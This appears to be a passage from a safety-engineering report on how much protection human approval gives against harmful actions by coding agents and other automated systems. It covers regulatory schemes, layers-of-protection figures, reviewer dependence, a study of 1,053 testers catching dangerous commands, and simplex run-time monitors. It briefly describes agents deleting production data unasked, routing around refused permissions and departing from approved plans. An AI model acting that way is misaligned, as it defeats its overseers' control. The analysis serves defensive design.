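In *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines a *critical task* as one that "would or could cause serious harm" to the patient or user, including compromised medical care, if somebody performs it incorrectly or not at all. The FDA doesn't require a probability to decide whether a task is critical. According to Research Collective, a consultancy, the FDA updated these definitions in 2026, so the current wording may differ.

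The definition covers errors of omission and commission in one sentence and is easy to apply early, when nobody knows how often users will make mistakes. But a small change in wording can greatly change which tasks count as critical. Emergo by UL (2021), another consultancy, points out that a 2016 draft from the FDA's drug centre left out the word "serious". Under that draft, a task is critical even if a mistake could cause only a minor bruise.

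The FDA's definition of a critical task, unlike this report's definition of a safety-critical human action, has no condition about other safeguards. A task is critical even if an alarm would almost certainly catch a mistake. The FDA considers safeguards later, when a company works out what evidence to submit. Agency staff explained the procedure at a public meeting in July 2026, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*.

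If a change to a device doesn't affect its users, uses, interface, training or labelling, the company sends only a conclusion and a short summary. For any other change, or for a new device, the company checks for critical tasks. If a new device has none, or a change neither adds nor affects any, a written rationale is enough. Otherwise, the company decides whether to submit new tests with users, based on the complexity of the interface, its history and the existing protections.

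For an implanted drug pump, a larger reservoir that leaves the dose calculations and the doctor's programming unchanged calls for a rationale. Replacing the programming unit's monochrome screen with a touchscreen and new menus calls for a full report with test results, because the change affects critical tasks on a complex device with a history of user errors. A simple single-use blade for drawing a drop of blood also has critical tasks, but it is similar enough to established products that new test data are unnecessary. These categories determine only what the company sends to the FDA. The company still has to manage the device's risks in every case.

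### Whether anybody can step in

The US military's standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882E (2012), rates software partly by how much freedom it has to cause harm before someone or something else can intervene. It has five *software control categories*. An invented gun turret can illustrate them:

1. *Autonomous*: the software aims and fires, and there is no planned way to detect an error and stop it safely in time.
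2. *Semi-autonomous*: the software aims and fires, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene. This category also includes a display that calls for immediate action by an operator to prevent an accident.
3. *Redundant fault tolerant*: the software issues the command to fire, but a gunner has to complete it, and several independent protections cover each known hazard.
4. *Influential*: the software gives the gunner safety-related information, but no accident follows if the gunner does nothing.
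5. *No safety impact*: the software counts spent ammunition for the accounts.

Engineers use the category and the severity of the worst outcome to determine how much analysis and testing the software needs. If someone could die, software in the first two categories requires analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, along with in-depth safety testing. Category 3 software does not require the code analysis, and category 4 software does not require the design analysis either.

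The standard therefore eases the designer's requirements somewhat when a gunner has to complete the command, but the gunner alone isn't enough for category 3. A coding agent that waits for a programmer's approval meets one requirement of that category, because a person has to complete the command. If that approval is the only safeguard on the live database, the agent lacks the independent protections that the category also requires.

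The categories are less helpful for a vehicle that asks people questions, because they deal with software that may mislead a person or act too fast for the person to keep up. In Austin, a person gave the taxi a false answer. An engineer could put the taxi in the right category and still overlook that kind of error.

### How many drivers would cope

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, uses the term *controllability* for the chance that people can avoid harm by reacting in time when such a system malfunctions. These people are usually drivers, but they can also be passengers or pedestrians. The classes are:

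- C0, controllable in general;
- C1, simply controllable, meaning that at least 99% of drivers or other people involved could usually avoid the harm;
- C2, normally controllable, meaning that 90% to 99% could;
- C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable, meaning that fewer than 90% could.

The percentages come from an explanatory annex. Engineers combine controllability with severity (S0 to S3) and exposure (E0 to E4). Exposure describes how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter. The result is either an *Automotive Safety Integrity Level* (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest, or a finding that ordinary quality management is enough.

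Suppose a fault in a steering assistant could pull a car out of its lane on a motorway. The crash could be fatal (S3), and cars often drive on motorways (E4). If the pull is so strong that few drivers could correct it, the fault is C3 and the steering system has to meet ASIL D. If the pull is weaker and 95% of drivers could correct it, the fault is C2 and the system has to meet ASIL C. If nearly all drivers could correct it, the fault is C1 and the system has to meet ASIL B. At C0, the standard requires no ASIL. Higher ASILs require more demanding methods of design, analysis and testing.

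The driver's ability to react thus reduces what the engineers must do. The scheme states how capable it assumes drivers are, so it is easier to challenge than a general claim that a driver is in control. In an empty driverless taxi, a steering fault that a driver could have corrected is C3, unless people outside can get out of the way. A remote worker who only gives advice could hardly correct it in time.

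### The EU's duty of effective oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess people for credit. It requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. It can consist of features the maker builds in, measures the maker specifies for the organisation using the system, or both.

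The overseers must be able, as appropriate, to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe stop. They must also remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, nobody may normally act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt some police and border uses from this rule.

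The Act is unusual in naming automation bias, which makes commission errors an explicit concern. Accepting a false match is a commission error, and a stop button doesn't help if the person sees no reason to press it. But awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy, because an overseer who understands it may still approve the hundredth prompt of the day without reading it.

Article 14 doesn't specify how much protection oversight may be assumed to give. It has no figure like the 99% behind C1 and sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors. Article 9 requires makers to reduce risks until the remaining risk is acceptable, so a maker who relies on an overseer has to find evidence of that person's performance elsewhere. The requirement that two people check biometric matches doesn't supply a figure either, since both may be looking at the same poor picture.

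The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The Act directs the European Commission to write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, and the European standards bodies have been drafting a standard, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. Following an officially recognised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance, but it does not show that an overseer will catch any particular share of errors.

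Article 14 does not directly cover driverless taxis or ordinary coding agents, because the Act leaves cars mainly to separate vehicle legislation and does not list general programming as a high-risk use. A coding agent could still come under the article if, for example, it became a safety component of critical infrastructure.

### What the schemes cover

The table shows how each scheme treats the two kinds of human error, the time available and the severity of the outcome.

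| Scheme | Omission | Commission | Time | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC screening of human actions | Yes | Yes, if the analyst includes the error in the risk model | Yes, with a separate method for fires | Core damage and large releases of radioactive material |
| Part 53, self-reliant plants | Yes | Yes, if credible | No deadline for operators, since the plant may not rely on them | Through the plant's safety limits |
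| FDA critical task | Yes | Yes | Not named | Serious harm |
| MIL-STD-882E control categories | Yes, as a failure to intervene | Barely | Yes | Separate rating, combined with the category |
| ISO 26262 controllability | Yes | Only as a failed reaction to a fault | Yes | Separate rating, combined with controllability |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, through the power to stop or override | Yes, through automation bias | No figure | Oversight must suit the risk |

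### What transfers poorly

All these schemes work best when designers can list in advance what people will have to do. A reactor has a limited set of emergency actions, and the NRC's guidance includes tables of those that tend to be important. The guidance warns that a new action may be highly significant even if it isn't in the tables. For a coding agent, new actions are routine, so a designer can't classify the "allow" button once and for all. It makes more sense to classify the agent's possible effects, such as deleting data that have no backup.

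A system can also change how people behave without changing what they see. One of the FDA's examples is software that detects lesions in the digestive tract. If the maker changes how well the algorithm detects lesions but leaves the interface alone, the FDA places the change in the category that requires the least evidence about users. This is reasonable if doctors keep checking the images as carefully as before. But if the software becomes very good, they may trust it more, check less, and miss the lesions it still overlooks. A system that learns or receives frequent updates could change in this way many times while its interface stays the same.

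ISO 26262, the car standard, deals with malfunctions, but an AI system can cause harm while all its parts work as designed, because it interprets a scene incorrectly. A separate standard, ISO 21448, addresses such hazards. The controllability percentages describe many drivers who each handle one car. They can't be applied directly to a small remote team, where one backlog can delay answers to many vehicles at once, as happened in San Francisco.

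The military categories depend on somebody having planned how to detect an error and intervene. With a gun turret, engineers can work out which circuit to cut. But a coding agent that is refused permission may try another route to the same goal, and that route may bypass the prompt. The designer of an agent in category 2 or 3 would have to show that the safeguard covers every route to the harm, including routes nobody thought of when the agent was built.

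## How much protection a human approval gives

A safety case needs a number for each safeguard, and the number for a person is often a guess. Engineers at refineries and chemical plants use the *probability of failure on demand*, the share of occasions on which a safeguard fails when a dangerous situation calls for it. A reviewer who misses one dangerous command in 10 has a failure probability of 0.1 and cuts the number of accidents to a tenth. That is a *risk reduction factor* of 10:

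risk reduction factor = 1 ÷ probability of failure on demand.

Case A assumed that the reviewer had a failure probability of 0.1. Plant engineers follow written rules about when they may assume that figure for a person. Approval prompts for coding agents don't fit those rules well. In a test that Anthropic published in August 2026, people who answered such prompts failed far more often than one time in ten.

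### What a person needs to earn credit

People can prevent an accident only if they notice that something is wrong. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the 2009 final report of the UK's Process Safety Leadership Group, says an alarm should have high priority, indicate the hazard clearly and stand out from the many other alarms in a control room. An approval prompt rarely meets these criteria. An alarm sounds when a sensor detects a dangerous condition, while a prompt appears when a command is of a type that needs permission. Most such commands are harmless, so the programmer has to find the danger as well as respond to it.

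The person also needs enough time to respond. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) say in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* that the time allowed for a response should usually be no more than half of the time before the accident becomes unavoidable. (An IPL is an independent protection layer, a safeguard that works without help from the others.) They also want operators to have more than 10 minutes if they must go out into the plant, or more than five if they can do everything from the control room. A reviewer with 60 seconds to block a command would have far less than these minimums. A prompt that waits indefinitely easily meets them, though a programmer in a hurry may still answer it in a second.

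Competence comes from instructions, training and practice. In *LOPA and Human Reliability*, Bridges and Clark (2011) tell analysts to assume that a person is certain to fail if any of these omits the required step. When a company uses drills as evidence, Bridges and Clark want everyone who might have to respond to practise about once a year. Few programmers are likely to practise refusing to approve commands.

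Noticing a danger does not help if the person can't act on it. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) describes a complete safeguard as "detect – think – do" and observes that companies often claim credit for detection alone. (HSE is the Health and Safety Executive, the UK's workplace safety regulator.) The fuel-storage report also advises caution about giving any credit when the operator may have to ask a supervisor what to do.

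Independence from the original failure is the hardest condition to meet. If an operator's mistake causes the problem, Bridges and colleagues give no credit for the same operator correcting it, because the cause of the mistake, such as tiredness or a bad instruction, is probably still present. The same problem arises when an agent asks a programmer to approve the result of her own careless instruction.

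A person who did not cause a problem can still depend on information from whoever did. The fuel-storage report describes a checker who confirms by sight that a valve is closed. If the colleague who closed it also pointed out which valve to check, both may be looking at the wrong one. A programmer who approves a deletion because the agent described the directory as "old test files" depends on the agent in the same way.

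### The usual credit for answering an alarm

Plant engineers assess combined safeguards with a *layers of protection analysis* (LOPA). The analyst picks one cause and one hazardous outcome, and estimates how often the cause arises. The analyst then multiplies that frequency by the failure probability of each independent safeguard to get the expected frequency of the outcome, and compares the result with a target.

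The fuel-storage report supplies the start of an example. An operator does a task once a week and makes a particular mistake one time in 100, so the mistake happens 52 × 0.01 = 0.52 times a year. Suppose the mistake is opening the wrong valve, which sends fuel into a tank that is nearly full. A different operator hears an alarm and fails to respond correctly one time in 10, and an automatic shut-off fails one time in 100. (These two safeguards and their figures are invented.) The tank then overflows

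0.52 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00052 times a year,

or about once in 1,900 years. If the operator who opened the wrong valve is also the one who has to answer the alarm, the factor of 0.1 disappears and the tank overflows about once in 190 years.

The 0.1 for the alarm comes from BS EN 61511-1, the British edition of an international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industry. The fuel-storage report cites its rule that an ordinary alarm, including the operator's response, may have a failure probability "of no less than 0.1". HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* applies the same limit, a risk reduction of up to 10. A company that claims more must design and manage the alarm, the operator and the equipment as a formal safety system. Even then, the fuel-storage report would not accept a claimed risk reduction of 100 or more, which is where the standard's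 second level of reliability starts.

So 0.1 is the best a company may claim for an ordinary alarm, and it must justify even that. The fuel-storage report calls for written response instructions, well-practised operators, someone present at all times, and a sensor and a means of acting that no other safeguard uses. It warns that performance may get worse in an emergency. Chambers says HSE would reject a claim if, for example, the operator relies on the sensor that controls the ordinary process or has other demands on their time.

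Bridges and Clark reach a similar figure in a different way. Under the best conditions, they expect a failure probability of about 0.05, which analysts normally round up to 0.1. Fatigue can multiply error rates by up to 20, and 20 × 0.05 = 1, so an exhausted operator may provide no protection. A poor display can multiply errors by 10 or more, and a badly managed workload by up to 10. These are a consultancy's rough upper limits, but they show that one poor condition can be enough to cancel a tenfold reduction in risk.

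For new cases, Bridges and colleagues offer a quick screen. An analyst may use 0.1 without further calculation if none of these statements is true:

- The operator has less than 15 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and act.
- The operator has to respond without explicit criteria and instructions.
- The response involves several people.
- Nothing shows the operator whether the response is working.

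An ordinary approval prompt fails on the second point because it offers "allow" and "refuse" but no criteria for choosing between them. A designer who follows this method therefore can't assume 0.1 and has to calculate or measure the figure.

In 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot north of London and the vapour exploded. According to Chambers, British fuel sites had until then relied on operators both to control tank filling and to reduce its risks. Afterwards they also had an electromechanical safeguard as the last layer of protection.

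### Why two reviewers don't multiply

Requiring a second person's approval probably reduces errors less than a simple calculation would predict. Suppose a programmer and a colleague each miss 10% of dangerous commands when working alone, and a command runs only if both approve it. If their mistakes were independent, 1% of dangerous commands would run (0.1 × 0.1). But the commands the programmer misses are probably harder to catch, and the colleague sees them on the same screen with the same misleading description.

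Safety engineers call this tendency to fail together *dependence*. The nuclear industry has long calculated it with THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that its five formulas are all versions of one:

probability that the colleague also misses = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *k*.

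Here *k* is the colleague's ordinary miss rate and *a* is the degree of dependence, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The handbook's levels correspond to *a* = 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 and 1. The table gives the results when each person's ordinary miss rate is 10%.

| Dependence | Colleague's miss rate once the programmer has missed | Result for *k* = 10% | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 10% | 1% |
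| Low | (1 + 19*k*) ÷ 20 | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) ÷ 7 | 23% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + *k*) ÷ 2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

At moderate dependence, the pair therefore misses more than twice as many commands as the simple multiplication gives. The colleague reduces the remaining risk by a factor of 4.4 at moderate dependence and 1.8 at high dependence, instead of 10.

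Better training for the colleague has a limited benefit. As *k* approaches zero, the moderate formula approaches 1/7, so even a colleague who never makes a mistake when working alone would miss about 14% of what the programmer missed. To get below that, the designer has to reduce the dependence, for example by giving the colleague a separate source of information about the directory's contents.

Analysts choose a level of dependence by judgment. THERP directs them to consider how closely related two tasks are and how close together they are in place and time. Under the approach in the fuel-storage report, analysts ask what would let the checker see an error that the first person could not see. If nobody can answer, they treat the dependence as complete and give the check no credit. Bridges and Clark are stricter and normally refuse credit for anyone in the same workgroup as the person who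 made the mistake, including supervisors, because people who work together come to trust each other. Under their rule, a programmer's review of a teammate's code would normally get no credit.

The numbers in the formulas are much less solid than they look. According to Yang and Park, nobody documented a technical basis for them, and the handbook itself recommended revising them once data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years. Yang and Park estimate *a* from experiments instead:

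*a* = (*m* − *w* × *k*) ÷ (*w* × (1 − *k*)),

where *w* is the number of trials in which the earlier action failed and *m* is the number in which both failed. They applied this to students who started up a simulated nuclear reactor. In eight pairs of actions, *a* ranged from about 0.2 to 1. Each estimate rests on only one or two joint failures, and *k* came from another method, so the individual values mean little. They do give a designer reason to check whether a safety case survives high dependence as well as moderate.

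The fuel-storage report warns that people may take less care when they know somebody will check their work. If this raises the programmer's miss rate from 10% to 20%, the pair misses 4.6% at moderate dependence. That is still better than one careful programmer, but nearly five times the 1% that the designer may have put in the safety case.

### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how often people catch a dangerous command. Anthropic published it to support a change to Claude Code, which by default would stop asking most individual subscribers and small teams to approve each action. An *automated reviewer*, a separate model, would allow or block the agent's actions instead.

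A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt could not cause anything dangerous to run.

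The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers caught six that the reviewer allowed.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

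Without any check, all 1,053 commands would have gone through. With the testers as the only check, 910 would have, which gives

1,053 ÷ 910 ≈ 1.16.

The testers therefore cut the risk by a factor of about 1.16, whereas an alarm response that meets the plant engineers' conditions can be credited with a factor of 10. The automated reviewer's factor was 1,053 ÷ 116, or about 9.1. If the reviewer in case A performed like these testers, and the checking program failed independently, the agent would cause about 0.43 accidents a year instead of 0.05.

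The testers would also have added little as a second check behind the automated reviewer. They caught six of the 116 commands it missed, or about 5%, which reduced the remaining risk by a factor of only 1.05. If their misses had been independent of the software's, they would have caught about 16. Putting the study's figures into Yang and Park's formula, with *w* = 116, *m* = 110 and *k* = 0.864, gives a degree of dependence of about 0.62, which is above THERP's "high" level. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on only six catches, and four more would have brought it below 0.4. But some dependence is plausible, since a command that the software misses may well look harmless to a person too.

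Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so their risk reduction factor fell from about 1.2 to 1.05. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Habituation is still the most likely explanation, and the automated reviewer's catch rate stayed flat.

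There are good reasons to doubt that the 13.6% figure would hold in other settings. Anthropic was testing its own product and had an interest in the result, although an outside vendor recorded the answers. The testers were not risking their own databases, so a wrong approval had no consequences for them. A programmer who knows a project well might recognise the live directory at once, which a hired tester could not do.

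Other features of the study probably helped the testers. They knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous, while real agents also propose commands whose danger depends on a detail the prompt doesn't show. These influences may not cancel out, so the true figure for working programmers could be much higher or lower. It would have to be more than six times the study's figure to reach the 90% that a failure probability of 0.1 requires.

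Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated reviewer. These users faced real consequences, but they chose their own settings, and those who approve commands by hand may do riskier work. The sample also includes only flagged sessions, so neither percentage is a rate for ordinary use.

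Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the automated reviewer missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in employees' real sessions, which corresponds to a reduction by a factor of about 6. Some of those actions are in the sample because an employee refused them, so people do sometimes stop a real danger. We can't tell from the sample how often they do, because it leaves out dangers that nobody noticed.

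Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. If those sessions contain 25% of the dangerous commands and people catch 13.6% of the rest, people catch about 10% overall, and the factor falls from 1.16 to 1.11. Many users also write standing rules that let whole classes of commands run without a prompt, which would lower the factor further.

### What approval rates can't tell

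Companies can count approvals far more easily than the dangerous actions that reviewers miss. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts (an earlier post gave 93%), and Anthropic suggests that many click through by reflex. These rates don't show how well users review prompts, because they don't include how many of the prompts were dangerous.

Suppose five prompts in 1,000 are dangerous and a programmer refuses 30. She may have caught all five and refused 25 harmless commands because she wanted something done differently. She may also have refused 30 harmless commands and let all five dangerous ones through. Her approval rate is 97% either way. In general,

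refusal rate = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*,

where *p* is the share of prompts that are dangerous, *c* is the share of dangerous prompts the person catches, and *f* is the share of safe prompts the person refuses. When *p* is tiny, the refusal rate mostly reflects *f*, and *c* could be almost anything.

The experiment could measure *c* because somebody knew which prompt was dangerous. Its results also look worse next to the ordinary refusal rate. Users refuse about 3% of all prompts, so a person who refused 3% at random would catch 3% of the dangerous ones by luck. The testers' 5% after 50 prompts is barely above that. (The comparison is rough, since the testers and the ordinary users are different people.)

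Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, compared with about 3% of single commands. This suggests that they read the plans, but neither the 39% nor the 97% approval rate for single commands measures how often users catch harmful actions. Many of the rejected plans would have harmed nobody. People reject plans because they prefer another approach or because the plan made them realise that they asked for the wrong thing. A programmer who rejects two plans in five could still overlook a sentence saying that the agent will empty a live directory.

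### Why people miss rare dangers

Automation bias and anchoring can both make a person worse at judging the commands they approve. Automation bias is over-reliance on a system's output, which the EU's AI Act warns about. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects it with anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Approvers are exposed to anchoring because an approval prompt always shows them the system's decision first.

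Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* reports that in a 2016 experiment with a simulated fire, every participant followed a robot guide instead of taking a clearly marked safe route, even though the robot had malfunctioned earlier. People who think a building is on fire have little time to reflect, so the result may overstate how readily people defer to a machine when working at a desk. Still, it makes it hard to argue that users will stop trusting a machine once they have seen it fail.

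The other tendency is the *rare-target effect*, in which people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things seldom appear. It differs from a *vigilance decrement*, which Htin describes as a decline in the ability to spot anomalies during passive monitoring. A rested reviewer can show the rare-target effect on the first prompt of the day if she expects it to be harmless.

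Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, shows why even a sensible person might behave this way. Imagine that each command gives the reviewer a feeling of suspicion that can be put on a scale. Safe commands average 0 and dangerous ones average 2, and both vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer refuses everything above some threshold. If a share *p* of commands is dangerous, she makes the fewest mistakes overall by choosing

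threshold = 1 + ½ ln((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*).

When half the commands are dangerous, the threshold is 1 and she misses 16% of the dangerous ones. When 10% are dangerous, she misses 54%. When 1% are dangerous, the threshold rises to 3.3 and she misses 90%. She can tell the commands apart equally well in all three cases, but she misses more as dangerous commands become rarer because refusing a suspicious one is then usually a mistake.

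A missed danger is normally worse than a needless refusal, and the model can include this. If one miss is as bad as 99 needless refusals, the threshold when 1% of commands are dangerous goes back to 1, and the reviewer again misses only 16% of the dangerous commands. But she also refuses 16% of the safe ones, or about 16 for every dangerous command she reviews. Few programmers would put up with that for long. The testers in Anthropic's study had no reason to put up with it, because a missed danger would not affect them.

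Real people don't calculate thresholds, and the figures are invented, but the model is useful for distinguishing remedies that look alike. Telling people to be more careful lowers the threshold, so they spend more time on safe commands. Removing routine prompts raises the share of the remaining commands that are dangerous. Raising that share from 1% to 10% would cut the miss rate from 90% to 54%, provided the removed prompts really were safe. Better information moves the two bell curves apart. If a clearer prompt doubled the distance between them, the reviewer would miss about 20% of dangerous commands, even if only one command in 100 were dangerous and the reviewer gave no extra weight to misses.

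### When people review well

Operators who answer plant alarms have several advantages over a programmer who answers an approval prompt. The alarm is supposed to be rare and to mean that something is wrong, and a guide tells the operator how to check whether it is real and how to respond. Bridges and colleagues regard people as especially useful in this role because they can recognise a false alarm and avoid an unnecessary shutdown. Bridges and colleagues still require records from drills, or another accepted method of validation, before a company may rely on an operator's response.

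A designer could have the agent run harmless commands without asking and stop for approval only when a check outside the agent finds a specific problem, such as a deletion with no recent backup. The prompt would state that problem, and the programmer could refer to written criteria for refusing. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) gives some support for attending to the prompt's wording. It cites research on browser warnings which found that presentation affects how people respond and that repeated exposure can reduce attention. Neither finding establishes how many dangerous commands a redesigned prompt would catch.

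Another approach is to have people form a view before they see the machine's. Htin describes a sentencing system in which judges would enter their own reasoning before seeing the computer's risk score, and a procedure would resolve any difference. A programmer could likewise name the directories she expects the agent to delete, and software could compare her list with the command. This takes more effort than clicking "allow", so it suits a few serious actions better than hundreds of small ones.

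Reviewing a plan gives people a better chance to think than reviewing single commands, because a plan arrives before the work starts and describes its purpose. But Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Even a careful review of the plan doesn't protect a person from an agent that departs from it, so the approval should count as protection only against dangers that were visible in the plan.

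Experienced users may watch for trouble instead of reading every approval prompt. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often, but also interrupted the agent more often. Watching would help with mistakes that unfold slowly, but would not stop a deletion that finishes in a second. According to the same paper, researchers know little about whether people who review code carefully are as careful with an agent's permission requests.

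Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In its earlier post, it called switching to the automated reviewer "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. This is consistent with the experiment, which tested people clicking through routine prompts. But neither post gives a catch rate for careful reviewers, so a designer who follows the advice has no figure to put in a safety case. The owner of a database may still have to approve its deletion, because the data are hers. But until someone measures how often such owners catch bad deletions, the safety case should give her approval no credit, meaning a factor of 1.

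## Whether a system can be safe whatever its human helpers do

A safety case can hold without giving credit to a human approval if something else prevents the harm. At the limit of this idea, a designer tries to build a system in which no human mistake or failure to respond can lead to a hazardous outcome. The self-reliant nuclear plants of Part 53 come close to this. Control theory, the mathematics of keeping a machine or process within chosen bounds, provides an exact way to state the claim that a system is safe whatever people do, and to find the premises behind that claim.

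### The claim in exact form

Call the state of the system *x*. For a car, this includes its own position and speed and those of everything around it. The system takes an action *u*, a person provides an input *h*, and together they produce the next state, *f*(*x*, *u*, *h*). Silence counts as an input, and so does a false answer. The designer picks a set *S* of states, none of which involves harm. The system is safe whatever people do if

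for every *x* in *S* and every *h*, there is an available *u* that puts *f*(*x*, *u*, *h*) in *S*.

A system that starts in *S* and always takes such an action never leaves *S*, because each step ends in a state where another safe step is possible.

This treats the person as a *disturbance*, the way an autopilot designer treats gusts of wind. The designer needs to know how hard gusts can push, but not how often they push the wrong way.

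Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish *S* from the larger set of states in which nothing bad has happened yet. They use a car that is heading for a wall. If it can brake at *a* metres per second squared and the wall is *d* metres away, its highest safe speed is

*v* = √(2*ad*).

With *a* = 6 and *d* = 27, that is 18 metres per second, or about 65 km/h. A car doing 20 metres per second at the same spot has not yet hit the wall but can no longer avoid it, so it is outside *S*.

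Suppose the car's software can't determine whether a grey shape ahead is a wall or a cloud of steam. When the car is 100 metres away and travelling at 18 metres per second, the software asks a remote worker. The car can hold its speed for another 73 metres, or about four seconds, before it has to brake. If nobody answers by then, it brakes and stops just short of the shape. The lack of an answer is harmless because the software can calculate when it must brake. A reply of "steam, drive on" is harder to handle.

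The order of the words in the claim also matters, because it means the system learns *h* before it chooses *u*. That suits answers and approvals, which software reads before it acts. But a passenger who grabs the steering wheel changes the car's motion directly. For inputs like that, the designer needs a single *u* that works for every *h*, and one may not exist.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

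In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover, and at about the third call an automatic system, Auto GCAS, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues use the incident to introduce *run-time assurance*, in which a mechanism checks a controller's commands during operation and replaces unsafe ones. The controller can be a person, as it was in the F-16, or a neural network.

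The best-known version is the *simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha developed. It combines a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple backup controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches between them. Each cycle has three steps:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to, and works out whether the backup could still keep the system safe from there.
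3. If it could, the command goes through. If not, the backup takes over.

For the car and the grey shape, the backup is full braking. Suppose the car needs 27 metres to stop, the monitor checks every half second, and the car travels 9 metres between checks. At 40 metres from the shape, the monitor allows the command "drive on", because 31 metres would remain at the next check. At 35 metres, only 26 would remain, so the monitor applies the brakes at once.

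Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, applies the same rule to any command whose correctness nobody can determine. The system rejects the command if it might lead to instability and otherwise accepts it. His examples include the Boeing 777, which has sophisticated new flight-control software and a secondary controller based on the much older control laws of the 747. The aircraft should stay within the range of conditions the older controller can handle. Crenshaw (2008) describes simplex more generally as a way to combine two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

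Simplex is attractive because the proof doesn't depend on what is inside the complex controller, so engineers can replace a neural network, or the person at the controls, without repeating the proof. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends simplex for machines with learned components because engineers can't anticipate everything such a machine will meet when they design, test and verify it.

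Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, list what a designer must prove when an AI system takes over from older control software that used to manage safety. The designer must show that a monitor will detect trouble and switch back to the older software in time, that the older software will then avoid an unsafe state, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the older software fail. Whether this is feasible depends largely on how fast the system can change state. The paper does not cover human interaction, so a designer who wants the system to be safe whatever people do must also prove that no person can make the older software fail.

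For a system that depends on human helpers, the argument comes down to five premises:

- A safe state exists.
- The system notices when it needs to go there.
- It can get there unaided.
- The state stays safe until help comes.
- The system can recognise harmful human input and refuse it.

### Whether there is a safe state at all

A vehicle parked off the road can usually stay where it is, but an aeroplane can't stop in mid-air. Designers of run-time assurance therefore use a *loiter circle*, a loop that the aeroplane can fly repeatedly without hitting anything. In their spacecraft example, Hobbs and colleagues include fuel in the spacecraft's state and require that it never run out. An aeroplane that has to meet the same condition can't circle for ever, because each lap uses fuel, so its safe set must also contain a route to a runway and a landing it can make without help.

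Whether a drug pump can be safe whatever people do depends on its task. Sha describes a pump that lets a patient press a button for more painkiller after surgery. The patient is a component that nobody can verify, and too much of the drug can kill. If the pump stops, the patient is in pain but does not overdose. But stopping a pump that delivers a drug to keep up a patient's blood pressure may be as deadly as running it too fast. The safe rate can also change with the patient's condition, and then no fixed setting stays safe for long without a nurse.

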